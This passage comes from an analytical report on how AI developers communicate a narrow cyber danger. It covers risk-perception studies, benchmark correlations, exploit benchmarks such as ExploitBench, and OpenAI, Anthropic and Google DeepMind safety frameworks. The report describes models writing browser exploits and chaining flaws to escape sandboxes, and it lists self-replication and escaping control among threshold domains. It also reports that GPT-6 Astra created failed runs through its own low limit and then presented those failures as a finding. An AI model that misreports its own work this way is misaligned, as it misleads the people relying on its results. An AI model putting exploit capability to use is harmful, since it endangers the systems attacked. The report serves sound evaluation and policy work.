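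Slovic's earlier work explains why some hazards frighten people more than their death tolls would suggest. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he reported that people's ratings of many hazards varied mainly in dread and unfamiliarity. Dread was high for hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and unfamiliarity was high for those that seemed new, hard to observe or slow to take effect. Nuclear power was high on both. College students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth.

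An exploit-writing model would probably rate high on unfamiliarity, since most people have never seen an exploit and could not tell if someone had used one against them. Its rating on dread is harder to guess, because ordinary data theft rarely kills anyone but an attack on a hospital or a power grid could. These ratings are educated guesses, since Slovic's surveys did not include such a model. He also argued that a small accident in a poorly understood system can cause great alarm because people take it as a sign of worse to come. Similarly, a model's ability to exploit a browser may worry people more as a sign of where AI is heading than as a threat to browsers.

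### From an announcement to the news

Most people learn of a danger from someone else's account of it. In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed the social amplification of risk framework, which explains how a message about danger grows or shrinks as it passes through society. *Media amplification under the floodlight* (Bryce, Dowling and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework's two stages. First, a signal event, such as the appearance of a new hazard, attracts attention, and "amplification stations" such as news organisations select and repeat parts of the message. Ripple effects follow, including boycotts, stigma and stricter regulation. A station can also weaken the message by playing it down or ignoring it.

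Rossmann, Meyer and Schulz tested the first stage on the 2009 swine flu pandemic in *The Mediated Amplification of a Crisis*. They compared 243 press releases from health authorities with 2,077 newspaper articles from ten European countries. The articles put more emphasis on conflict, damage and emotion, and more often framed the story around risks and uncertainty. The press releases more often offered reassurance, new evidence or advice on what to do. Both quality newspapers and tabloids differed from the press releases in this way, though the tabloids were more dramatic. The gap was large during the vaccination campaign, when health authorities clearly recommended the vaccine and journalists reported doubts about it.

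If journalists treat AI in the same way, they may give more space to a quarrel over whether a danger is real than to the limits the developer put on its claim. Readers would then see the most alarming version of the claim alongside the most dismissive reply, which would encourage both misreadings. But Rossmann and colleagues assumed that press releases were a neutral baseline. A company announcing its own product has more to gain from attention than a health ministry does, so the exaggeration could begin in the press release. They also measured emphasis rather than scope, and an article can be more dramatic than its source without describing any danger beyond the one in the source.

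Bryce and colleagues searched 271,854 articles about risk, published by 17 US news outlets between January 2000 and July 2021, for bursts of unusually heavy coverage. They confirmed 14 such signal events, which received an average of 40 days of coverage each and together made up only about 3% of the articles. Technology accounted for 6% of risk news and had one signal event, while health had four. So over those two decades, a technological danger seldom set off a lasting burst of coverage.

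The articles about technology often used the words "security" and "vulnerability". Journalists therefore already had words for cyber danger that did not depend on ideas about superintelligence, which may be one reason so many commentators read the Mythos Preview announcement as a story about cybersecurity. However, the study ended before ChatGPT's release, and AI has since become a much larger subject of news. Bryce and colleagues also counted coverage without checking its accuracy, so their results do not show whether reporters widened the claims.

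They did find that coverage of COVID-19 reduced coverage of other risks, so attention to one danger can come at the expense of others, at least in newspapers. Critics of catastrophic warnings about AI similarly complain that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that are already happening, such as bias and misinformation.

In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about catastrophic AI risks reduce concern about present harms. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK, they showed participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry. This is mildly good news for anyone announcing one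 danger, since it suggests that worrying people about one risk need not make them worry less about others. But readers could keep worrying about bias and still assume that a model with a cybersecurity warning is safe in biology.

### Human-like wording and alarming content

Many critics blame exaggerated beliefs about AI on language that makes it sound human. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that a sentence like "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the program as a speaker with intentions. They recommend describing AI by the particular capacities it has shown. The recommendation may be sound, but their article reviews existing work and includes no new test of the effect on readers.

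Hou, Hao and colleagues ran such a test with 815 people for *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. Four groups read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. The researchers had rewritten each explanation in two versions, only one of which described the AI in human terms. For example, one text said that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

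The wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are if there is an effect with how likely they are if there is none. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can provide evidence that an effect is absent. With the two technologies combined, 12 of 13 measures favoured no effect of human-like wording, and the last, on whether AI would match human teachers, was inconclusive. The researchers note that repeated exposure over months might still have an effect.

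A fifth group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of published articles about catastrophic AI risks, including a comparison with the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). Their views on whether humans might lose control of AI showed no clear change. The evidence favoured no change in their overall views on AI replacing human workers, which included whether it would equal doctors and teachers.

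This result bears on the worry that an alarming announcement will make people believe in superintelligence. A text written to alarm changed how people felt about AI, as the affect heuristic would predict, but did not noticeably raise their opinion of its general abilities. The evidence is limited because the researchers compared the Doomsday group's answers only before and after reading, with no matching group that read something harmless. The questions about safety testing also differed between the two surveys, which may explain some of the change in those answers. And because the packet warned about AI as a whole, the study could not show whether people stretch a warning about one domain to cover others.

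Presentation can affect what people believe about a model when it changes the message itself. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed people five-minute videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, while a control group watched nothing. Among the 470 participants, those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that the models had mental capacities such as intentions and memory. The machine and tool videos did not change those beliefs. They found the same pattern in a second study with 604 people.

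Hou and colleagues kept the facts and changed the phrasing, whereas the companion video made a different claim about what language models are. The two studies also measured different things, and a person can credit an AI with intentions without changing their mind about safety testing. Together, the studies suggest that an occasional "the model decided" is less of a risk for a developer than a mistaken account of what the model is or can do.

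### What researchers have tested on AI

None of these experiments warned people about one domain and then asked what they believed about the others. The table separates evidence involving AI from evidence that comes from other hazards or from judgements of people.

| Mechanism | Evidence involving AI | Borrowed evidence | Bearing on a one-domain warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projecting human difficulty | Found by Dreyfuss and Raux; no significant effect on bids in Anthis and colleagues | None needed | Plausible for both misreadings |
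| Expecting linked abilities | Found by Kelly and colleagues and Biswas and colleagues, but most random question pairs in Vafa and colleagues changed no beliefs | Halo effect in ratings of soldiers | Most direct support for over-generalisation |
| Affect heuristic | Consistent with the Doomsday result in Hou and colleagues | Nuclear power, gas, preservatives | Predicts disapproval more than belief in superintelligence |
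| Dread and unfamiliarity | No direct test | Slovic's hazard surveys | Plausible |
| Media amplification | Technology news up to 2021 in Bryce and colleagues | Swine flu coverage in Rossmann and colleagues | Plausible for drama, unknown for scope |
| Human-like wording | Little effect in Hou and colleagues; companion videos had an effect in Chen and colleagues | None needed | Probably minor in a single announcement |
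| Crowding out other concerns | Not found by Hoes and Gilardi | COVID-19 coverage displaced other risk news | Does not settle false reassurance |

The experiments on AI ability mostly used harmless tasks such as trivia, diagrams and grammar. Their participants were usually deciding whether to rely on a tool, whereas someone reading about a dangerous model is deciding how worried to be. Fear might make people generalise more widely than they do about trivia, or it might make them look harder at the details. There is even less direct evidence about why people dismiss warnings as hype, because the experiments measured lost confidence in a tool's competence and did not test disbelief in a developer's warning.

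## Measure how narrow the capability is

A developer that calls its model dangerous in cybersecurity but mediocre elsewhere needs evidence for both claims. Kelly and colleagues found that people expect an AI's abilities to rise and fall together, so many readers may doubt the second claim. They would be right to doubt it if real models' test scores in different domains also rise together.

### How closely abilities rise together

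Psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean that abilities are correlated, not just that someone has many of them, as Krakauer explains in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers can look for the same pattern in AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark (a standard test) as an exam.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applied principal component analysis to models' test scores in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum accounted for about half of the variation. The tests ranged from science questions to coding and competition mathematics, but the weights were all positive and broadly similar, so a model that did better on one test generally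 did better on the rest.

The next-largest pattern was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and carrying out multi-step tasks, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were OpenAI's, which explains the "Claudiness" in the title.

In *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank models. A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for two tests in the same subject and 0.68 for two tests in different subjects. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

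An invented example shows what such correlations would imply for a dangerous model. Suppose that models' cybersecurity scores and overall scores both follow bell curves, and that the dangerous model is two standard deviations above average in cybersecurity, which puts it ahead of about 98% of models. If the correlation between the two scores is r, the model's expected overall score, in standard deviations above average, is

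2 × r

with a spread of √(1 − r²) around that value. At r = 0.8, the expected score is 1.6 and the spread is 0.6. To be merely average, the model would have to fall 1.6 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 2.7 spreads short of expectation, and the chance of falling at least that far is about 0.4%.

| Correlation (r) | Expected overall score | Chance of being average or worse overall | Chance of being at least as exceptional overall as in cybersecurity |
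|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 26% | 7% |
| 0.68 | 1.4 | 3% | 19% |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4% | 25% |

Readers who hear about the exploits and conclude that the model is probably strong in general would therefore usually be right, even at the lowest correlation in the table. But they would be wrong about three times in four, even at the highest correlation, if they concluded that it is as far ahead in everything as it is in hacking.

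The correlation in the middle row is Epoch AI's figure for tests in different subjects, which may be too high for this purpose. Epoch AI warns that correlations are higher when tests cover many years of models, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Among models released in the same few months, the correlation is probably lower, so lopsided models would be more common. "Average" in the table means average for an AI model, so an average model could still know more biology than most people.

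Researchers disagree about how many general abilities AI models have. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another found one. Part of the difficulty is choosing the tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most human abilities, but AI may need a different set.

Even if scores rise together, the reason matters. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them only because developers work on each one. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds.

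If the deep explanation is right, a leap in exploit writing is itself a reason to worry about biology, but if the contingent explanation is right, a regulator would learn more by asking what the developer trained the model to do. Epoch AI took "Claudiness" as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models did not turn out exceptional at advanced mathematics. According to Anthropic, however, Mythos Preview's hacking skill emerged without explicit training, which is evidence for at least some transfer. Because writing exploits is close to writing code, this transfer is weak evidence that the skill would extend to biology.

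### How uneven a strong model can be

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates each model's capability and each test's difficulty on the same scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150.

A single score can hide differences between domains. Lee broke the index down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led overall with 166 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. These gaps are small next to the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so they fit a broadly strong model with some unevenness.

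The weakness in software engineering seems to have persisted. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues tested newer models on 206 tasks in eleven domains, including cybersecurity and biology (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

Results can also differ sharply between tasks in a single occupation. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI studied how coding agents, AI models that carry out multi-step programming work, were speeding up its own researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents succeeded without help an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code to run and serve models. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March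 to 46% in October. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so the rise may not reflect ability alone.

Tests on real work show wider gaps. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then treated those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

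By November both companies had newer models, and Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable 5.2 on average, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's general index. Models with similar overall scores can therefore perform quite differently at real work.

Whether a model counts as mediocre depends on the comparison. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI completes real freelance projects, such as architecture or video work, to a standard that a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 set a record of 15.8%, about twice the rate of Opus 4.8 and far above the 2.5% the best agent scored when the benchmark first appeared. Yet Fable 5 still failed about five projects in six. Willison's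 *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026) calls Fable 5 a "defanged Mythos", so the model that alarmed bankers in its unrestricted form did not meet a client's standard on most freelance projects.

Experts who try the newest models disagree about how much the remaining gaps matter. Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. It considers Fable 5.2 "almost" there, though still well behind people in some areas. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that such research remains hard for frontier agents. It calls its findings tentative and discloses that its researchers already held a known position in the debate about superintelligence.

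On this evidence, "dangerous in cybersecurity but mediocre elsewhere" will rarely describe a leading general-purpose model in late 2026 if "mediocre" means compared with other AI models. It may describe a smaller model trained heavily on code. It may also describe a leading model compared with competent professionals, but a developer making that comparison has to say what kind of work it covers.

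### How narrow the danger is within cybersecurity

A model may also be dangerous at only some tasks within a domain. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding vulnerabilities from developing exploits, since an attacker needs both. It found strong evidence that Mythos Preview was a leap in developing exploits and weaker evidence of a leap in finding vulnerabilities.

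In the best-known test, Mythos Preview successfully exploited flaws in Firefox 181 times and Opus 4.6 did so twice. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 had several hundred attempts. Both models worked on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, the component that runs programs embedded in web pages. In 29 further attempts, Mythos Preview gained control of a register, a small store inside the processor, which is a step towards an exploit. Firefox's developers had already fixed all these flaws in version 148, so the test measured skill at exploiting known flaws, not at finding new ones.

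As Marcus objected, the Firefox test ran with sandboxing off, so its figure is a poor forecast of real attacks, where an attacker would also have to defeat the sandbox. The missing sandbox does not explain the difference between the two models, because both were tested on the same flaws.

A later test, ExploitBench, dealt with the objection more directly. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built it from 41 repaired flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. The model receives the flawed version and the repair, and has to write an exploit with V8's own sandbox on. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview ran code of its choice in the V8 process for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did this for any flaw with the same test software, although one did so for two flaws with its own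 private software. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and the benchmark's creators checked the results.

Even the highest level of success on ExploitBench is less than a full attack on a computer. Cheng and colleagues compare it to taking over one browser tab, and an attacker would usually need further flaws to get from the tab into the rest of the machine. Anthropic did report one case in which Mythos Preview chained four flaws to escape both the browser's and the operating system's sandboxes.

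Another benchmark, ExploitGym, covers 898 repaired flaws in browsers, the Linux operating system and other software. With protections off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 15. That is about ten times as many successes, compared with about ninety times as many on Firefox. Neither ratio measures how much more dangerous Mythos Preview was. A ratio becomes very large when the weaker model succeeds only once or twice, and two more successes by Opus 4.6 on Firefox would have halved the Firefox ratio.

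To get a steadier measure, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the best scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview reached its score about seven months before the trend would have (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 on the index is somewhat uncertain, although Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview much better at developing exploits.

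People disagreed publicly about that lead partly because they were comparing different model versions and tests. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and a stronger version that it gave to partners in April. Some people who saw little difference between the companies' models were looking at results for the early version. Others relied on tests that both models had almost completed, which could not show a gap. Epoch AI notes that, in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the April version finished a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

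Figures in months also need some caution. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay, compares the Epoch index with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same size as the step from 115 to 130. Converting a score to months gives readers a familiar unit, but it still treats the past trend as a straight line. The index is also narrower than its name suggests, since most of its benchmarks test exploit building and only one, from Microsoft, explicitly tests defence.

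To show that a model's lead in cybersecurity is narrow, a developer would also need to calculate its lead on a general score. A model seven months ahead in cybersecurity is lopsided if it is one month ahead overall, but if it is seven months ahead overall too, it is a better model in general.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret, because no public benchmark of that skill is still difficult enough to separate the best models. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 major organisations, including partners in Project Glasswing. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's usage credits probably paid for much more searching, which would have turned up more flaws with an older model too. Aisle's experiment with small models also suggests that cheaper systems could already recognise some flaws when given the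 relevant code.

Mythos Preview's results were less impressive on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Curl's code is among the most heavily checked in the world, and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems better than the earlier tools.

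Epoch AI infers that the earlier tools had already found the flaws in curl that Mythos Preview would have found. That is plausible, but curl may also have had few flaws left, in which case even a much better model would have done no better. One unusually clean project can't settle how the model compares with its predecessors on ordinary software. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model did not find any new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in this area is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. That would still save defenders and attackers a lot of time.

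The capability was also soon no longer unique to one company's model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a November experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, attacked six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It derived the attacks from fixes that had not yet reached users. It built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer, but it failed against Chrome. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. A measurement of a dangerous capability therefore needs a date and a list of the models the developer compared.

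### Formats for a capability profile

Several organisations have designed formats that a developer could use for a capability profile, although their purpose was to track progress towards human-level AI, not to warn about a danger.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates performance and generality separately. Its performance levels are emerging (about as good as an unskilled person), competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. Each level can apply to a narrow set of tasks or to a wide range, so a model could be rated expert at writing exploits but only competent in general. This format fits the developer's problem, but it gives everything outside cybersecurity a single rating.

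The OECD's *AI Capability Indicators* (2025) rate AI on nine scales, including language, vision and problem solving, with five levels on each. The OECD designed them to describe the state of AI as a whole, so they suit a government's annual review better than one company's announcement. The "manipulation" scale covers handling physical objects, and a reader could easily confuse it with the harmful manipulation of people that the EU's code of practice requires companies to assess.

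Google DeepMind's newer framework, from 2026, divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and compares a system with the range of human performance on each. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a similar approach, starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides general intelligence into broad abilities and many narrow ones. Psychologists derived that theory from more than a century of analysing ability tests.

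These formats would show unevenness well. But hospital managers want to know whether a model can attack their systems, and scores for faculties such as working memory are a poor guide to that danger. Epoch AI's index and GDPx are closer to what they need because both have separate results for cybersecurity, and GDPx also covers biology. However, Kan and colleagues chose GDPx's domains for their commercial value, and a model that helps a biologist with valuable work may not help a novice make a weapon.

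| Format | What it rates | Scale | Main limitation for a one-domain warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI* | Narrow and general ability | Five levels of human skill | One rating for everything outside the domain |
| OECD indicators | Nine abilities | Five levels | Rates AI as a whole, with no cybersecurity scale |
| Google DeepMind's ten faculties | Ten kinds of thinking | Range of human performance | No row for cybersecurity or biology |
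| *A Definition of AGI* | Broad and narrow human abilities | Comparison with people | No row for cybersecurity or biology |
| Epoch index | General ability, with scores for some subjects | Points, relative to other models | No measure of harm |
| GDPx, from Kan and colleagues | Eleven fields of work | Scores on 206 tasks | Measures useful work, not misuse |

A single overall score is easier to report than several scores, but it can't show whether a danger is narrow. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends Epoch AI's method to four kinds of skill, partly because some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI, which makes a single scale of difficulty misleading.

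### A partial profile of GPT-6 Astra

A developer could avoid most of these limitations by giving each domain that matters for harm its own row and recording what each result compares the model with. The table does this for GPT-6 Astra, using a few public results.

| Domain | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 166 on the Epoch index, from Lee | First; Fable 5.1 scored 164 |
| Mathematics | 170, from Lee | A record |
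| Software engineering | 164, from Lee | Behind Fable 5.1 at 167 |
| Operating a computer | 72.6% on the OSWorld 2.0 test, from OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% |
| Research and office work | 65% of criteria, from Hong and colleagues | Below the standard for an employee |
| Writing exploits | 100% on ExploitBench, from OpenAI | The maximum score |
| Attacking a defended network from start to finish | No result entered | Unknown |
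| Chemical and biological weapons | No result entered | Unknown |
| Harmful manipulation of people | No result entered | Unknown |
| Escaping human control | No result entered | Unknown |

Outside cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra led other models in general ability and mathematics and came close to leading in software engineering. But its everyday work fell short of what Hong and colleagues expect from a person.

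The 100% on ExploitBench should be read as a minimum, because once a model reaches the top score, the test can't show how much further its ability goes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities used in AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The rows use different scales, so 72.6% at operating a computer and 65% at office work do not show that the model is better at operating a computer. Scores on the same scale can also change. By November, Bogaart and colleagues were giving GPT-6 Astra's general score as 169 instead of 166. Epoch AI had begun to publish the probability that one model is better than another. It was 99% for GPT-6 Astra against Fable 5.1 but 72% against Claude Opus 5.5, so the certainty behind a first-place ranking can vary widely.

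The rows without results need the most careful labelling. "No result entered" means only that the table has no figure for that domain, and OpenAI may well have tested GPT-6 Astra in all four. A developer filling in the table for its own model could be more specific and write "not tested", "tested, inconclusive" or "tested, result withheld". Hospital and biosecurity officials would draw a different conclusion from each.

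Correlations between abilities can help a developer decide which of these gaps to fill first. A model with a high general score is more likely to be strong in biology, where a missed danger could be catastrophic, so biology is among the worst rows to leave empty for a model like GPT-6 Astra. A small model that has poor general scores but is surprisingly good at exploits would be less alarming, but its developer would still have to run at least a few biology tests before calling the danger narrow.

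## Decide whether a threshold has been crossed and say what that means

GPT-6 Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench does not by itself show that the model needs stronger safeguards. Someone has to decide that, usually by comparing the evidence with a capability threshold, which is a level of ability that the company set in advance. The threshold describes what a model could do in the world, while most tests measure something simpler, so the decision always involves judgement. Companies also report these decisions in similar phrases that mean different things.

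### From a test result to a decision

The biology assessment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a good example of the process because OpenAI published both the scores and the threshold for each test. It began with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how. Under OpenAI's rules, a model has "High" capability in this domain if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI hypothesized that the most likely obstacle for a novice would be laboratory work, especially the hands-on knowledge needed to work out why an experiment has failed.

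Asking novices to make a weapon would be dangerous, so OpenAI used proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that need similar skills. It gave Astra four sets of questions and compared its scores with those of human experts. For three of the sets, the threshold was roughly the score that only the top fifth of experts reach.

| Proxy task | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
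|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory methods (108) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice (60) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory methods (156) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column adjusts for refusals, because OpenAI trains Astra to refuse some dangerous questions and the ordinary score may understate what the model knows. The adjustment changes the result in the third test, where it adds 16 questions to Astra's total. Astra would have had to answer ten of them correctly to match the experts, which is plausible but remains an assumption.

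Astra passed three of the four thresholds when refusals were counted as correct. OpenAI suspects that two of those three tests have become too easy to be informative. As a precaution, it decided to treat the model as High, but said that laboratory trials with people might change this decision.

Expert judgement matters even more at the next level, "Critical", where a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. One proxy task was to predict how well bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of various mammals. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.75 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that choosing a number was difficult. Astra scored at most 0.45 and also fell short on the other three tests, so OpenAI decided it was not Critical in biology.

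The last step is to choose safeguards. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends them, and the company's leadership decides whether they are sufficient.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI could test the dangerous ability more directly. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Hardened systems have strong extra protections.

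ExploitBench is a weak proxy for either condition because it uses known flaws. Astra may also have seen some of them in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled and used a different one. OpenAI therefore built a newer test from flaws published after Astra's training cutoff, and Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's security experts then asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, and gave it no advice along the way. Astra needed 29 hours to take over a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

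Results from Irregular, an outside security company, were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges with real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical, which seems reasonable because browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software in common use. But two systems are not obviously "many", and Irregular's results show that Astra failed against some targets under its test conditions. OpenAI had to judge how far the two successes would generalise.

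### What the companies' frameworks cover

AI companies publish their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compared those of six member companies in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) and found two common thresholds for cybersecurity. The first is crossed when a model would significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second when it could carry out a whole attack by itself. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of unknown flaws as a major step.

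The agreement is loose. Companies describe the help a model gives as "significant" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum notes that they must use their own judgement about what these words mean. They also have no settled definition of a well-defended target. The forum recommends basing a decision on several kinds of evidence, but the field does not yet know which combination is enough. Most of the frameworks focus on novices and pay little attention to skilled, well-funded attackers, who could do the most damage.

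The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ in what they track and in what happens when a model crosses a threshold.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025), under revision | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) |
| Domains | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment |
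| Cybersecurity levels | High and Critical | None | Cyber uplift level 1 |
| Effect of crossing | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Planned safeguards and a published analysis of the risk | Protection against theft of the model and a reviewed safety argument before release |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High can't be released until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model rated Critical needs such safeguards even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI also studies some less understood dangers, such as a model copying itself without permission, but doesn't give them the same formal levels, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk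 framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but OpenAI still used the existing definition of Critical when it assessed Astra in September.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cybersecurity threshold, so the company could not cite one when it withheld Mythos Preview. As of January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum listed a cybersecurity entry for Anthropic, but Anthropic rewrote the policy in February.

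Anthropic still restricts its models' hacking skills. According to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its publicly available models block most cybersecurity work, and only approved professionals get wider access. In November it postponed a model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). "No threshold crossed" can therefore be true of a model that its developer considers too risky to release, because the developer may have no threshold for the dangerous domain.

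Google DeepMind's cybersecurity level is the least specific of the three. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model reaches it by providing enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This defines risk more than ability, since expected harm depends on who attacks and how often. Anyone checking a decision against it would need to know how Google DeepMind estimates the harm.

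Some thresholds are much more precise. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress. As an example, Anthropic supposes that developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and become three times as efficient in using it, so that effective computing power grows by

3 × 3 = 9 times a year.

Two years of progress in one would then mean

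9 × 9 = 81 times.

A company could at least try to measure this, though it would also have to judge whether AI had caused the acceleration.

The consequences of crossing a threshold can also change. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the safeguards it plans to use from those it thinks the whole industry needs, and it does not promise to meet the second set alone. It argues that a careful company that stopped while others continued could leave the world less safe. Critics can reply that a threshold is less informative if a company may cross it without meeting the standard it recommends. A reader who remembers the earlier policy may think that Anthropic has stopped development and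 deployment when it reports that a model has crossed a threshold.

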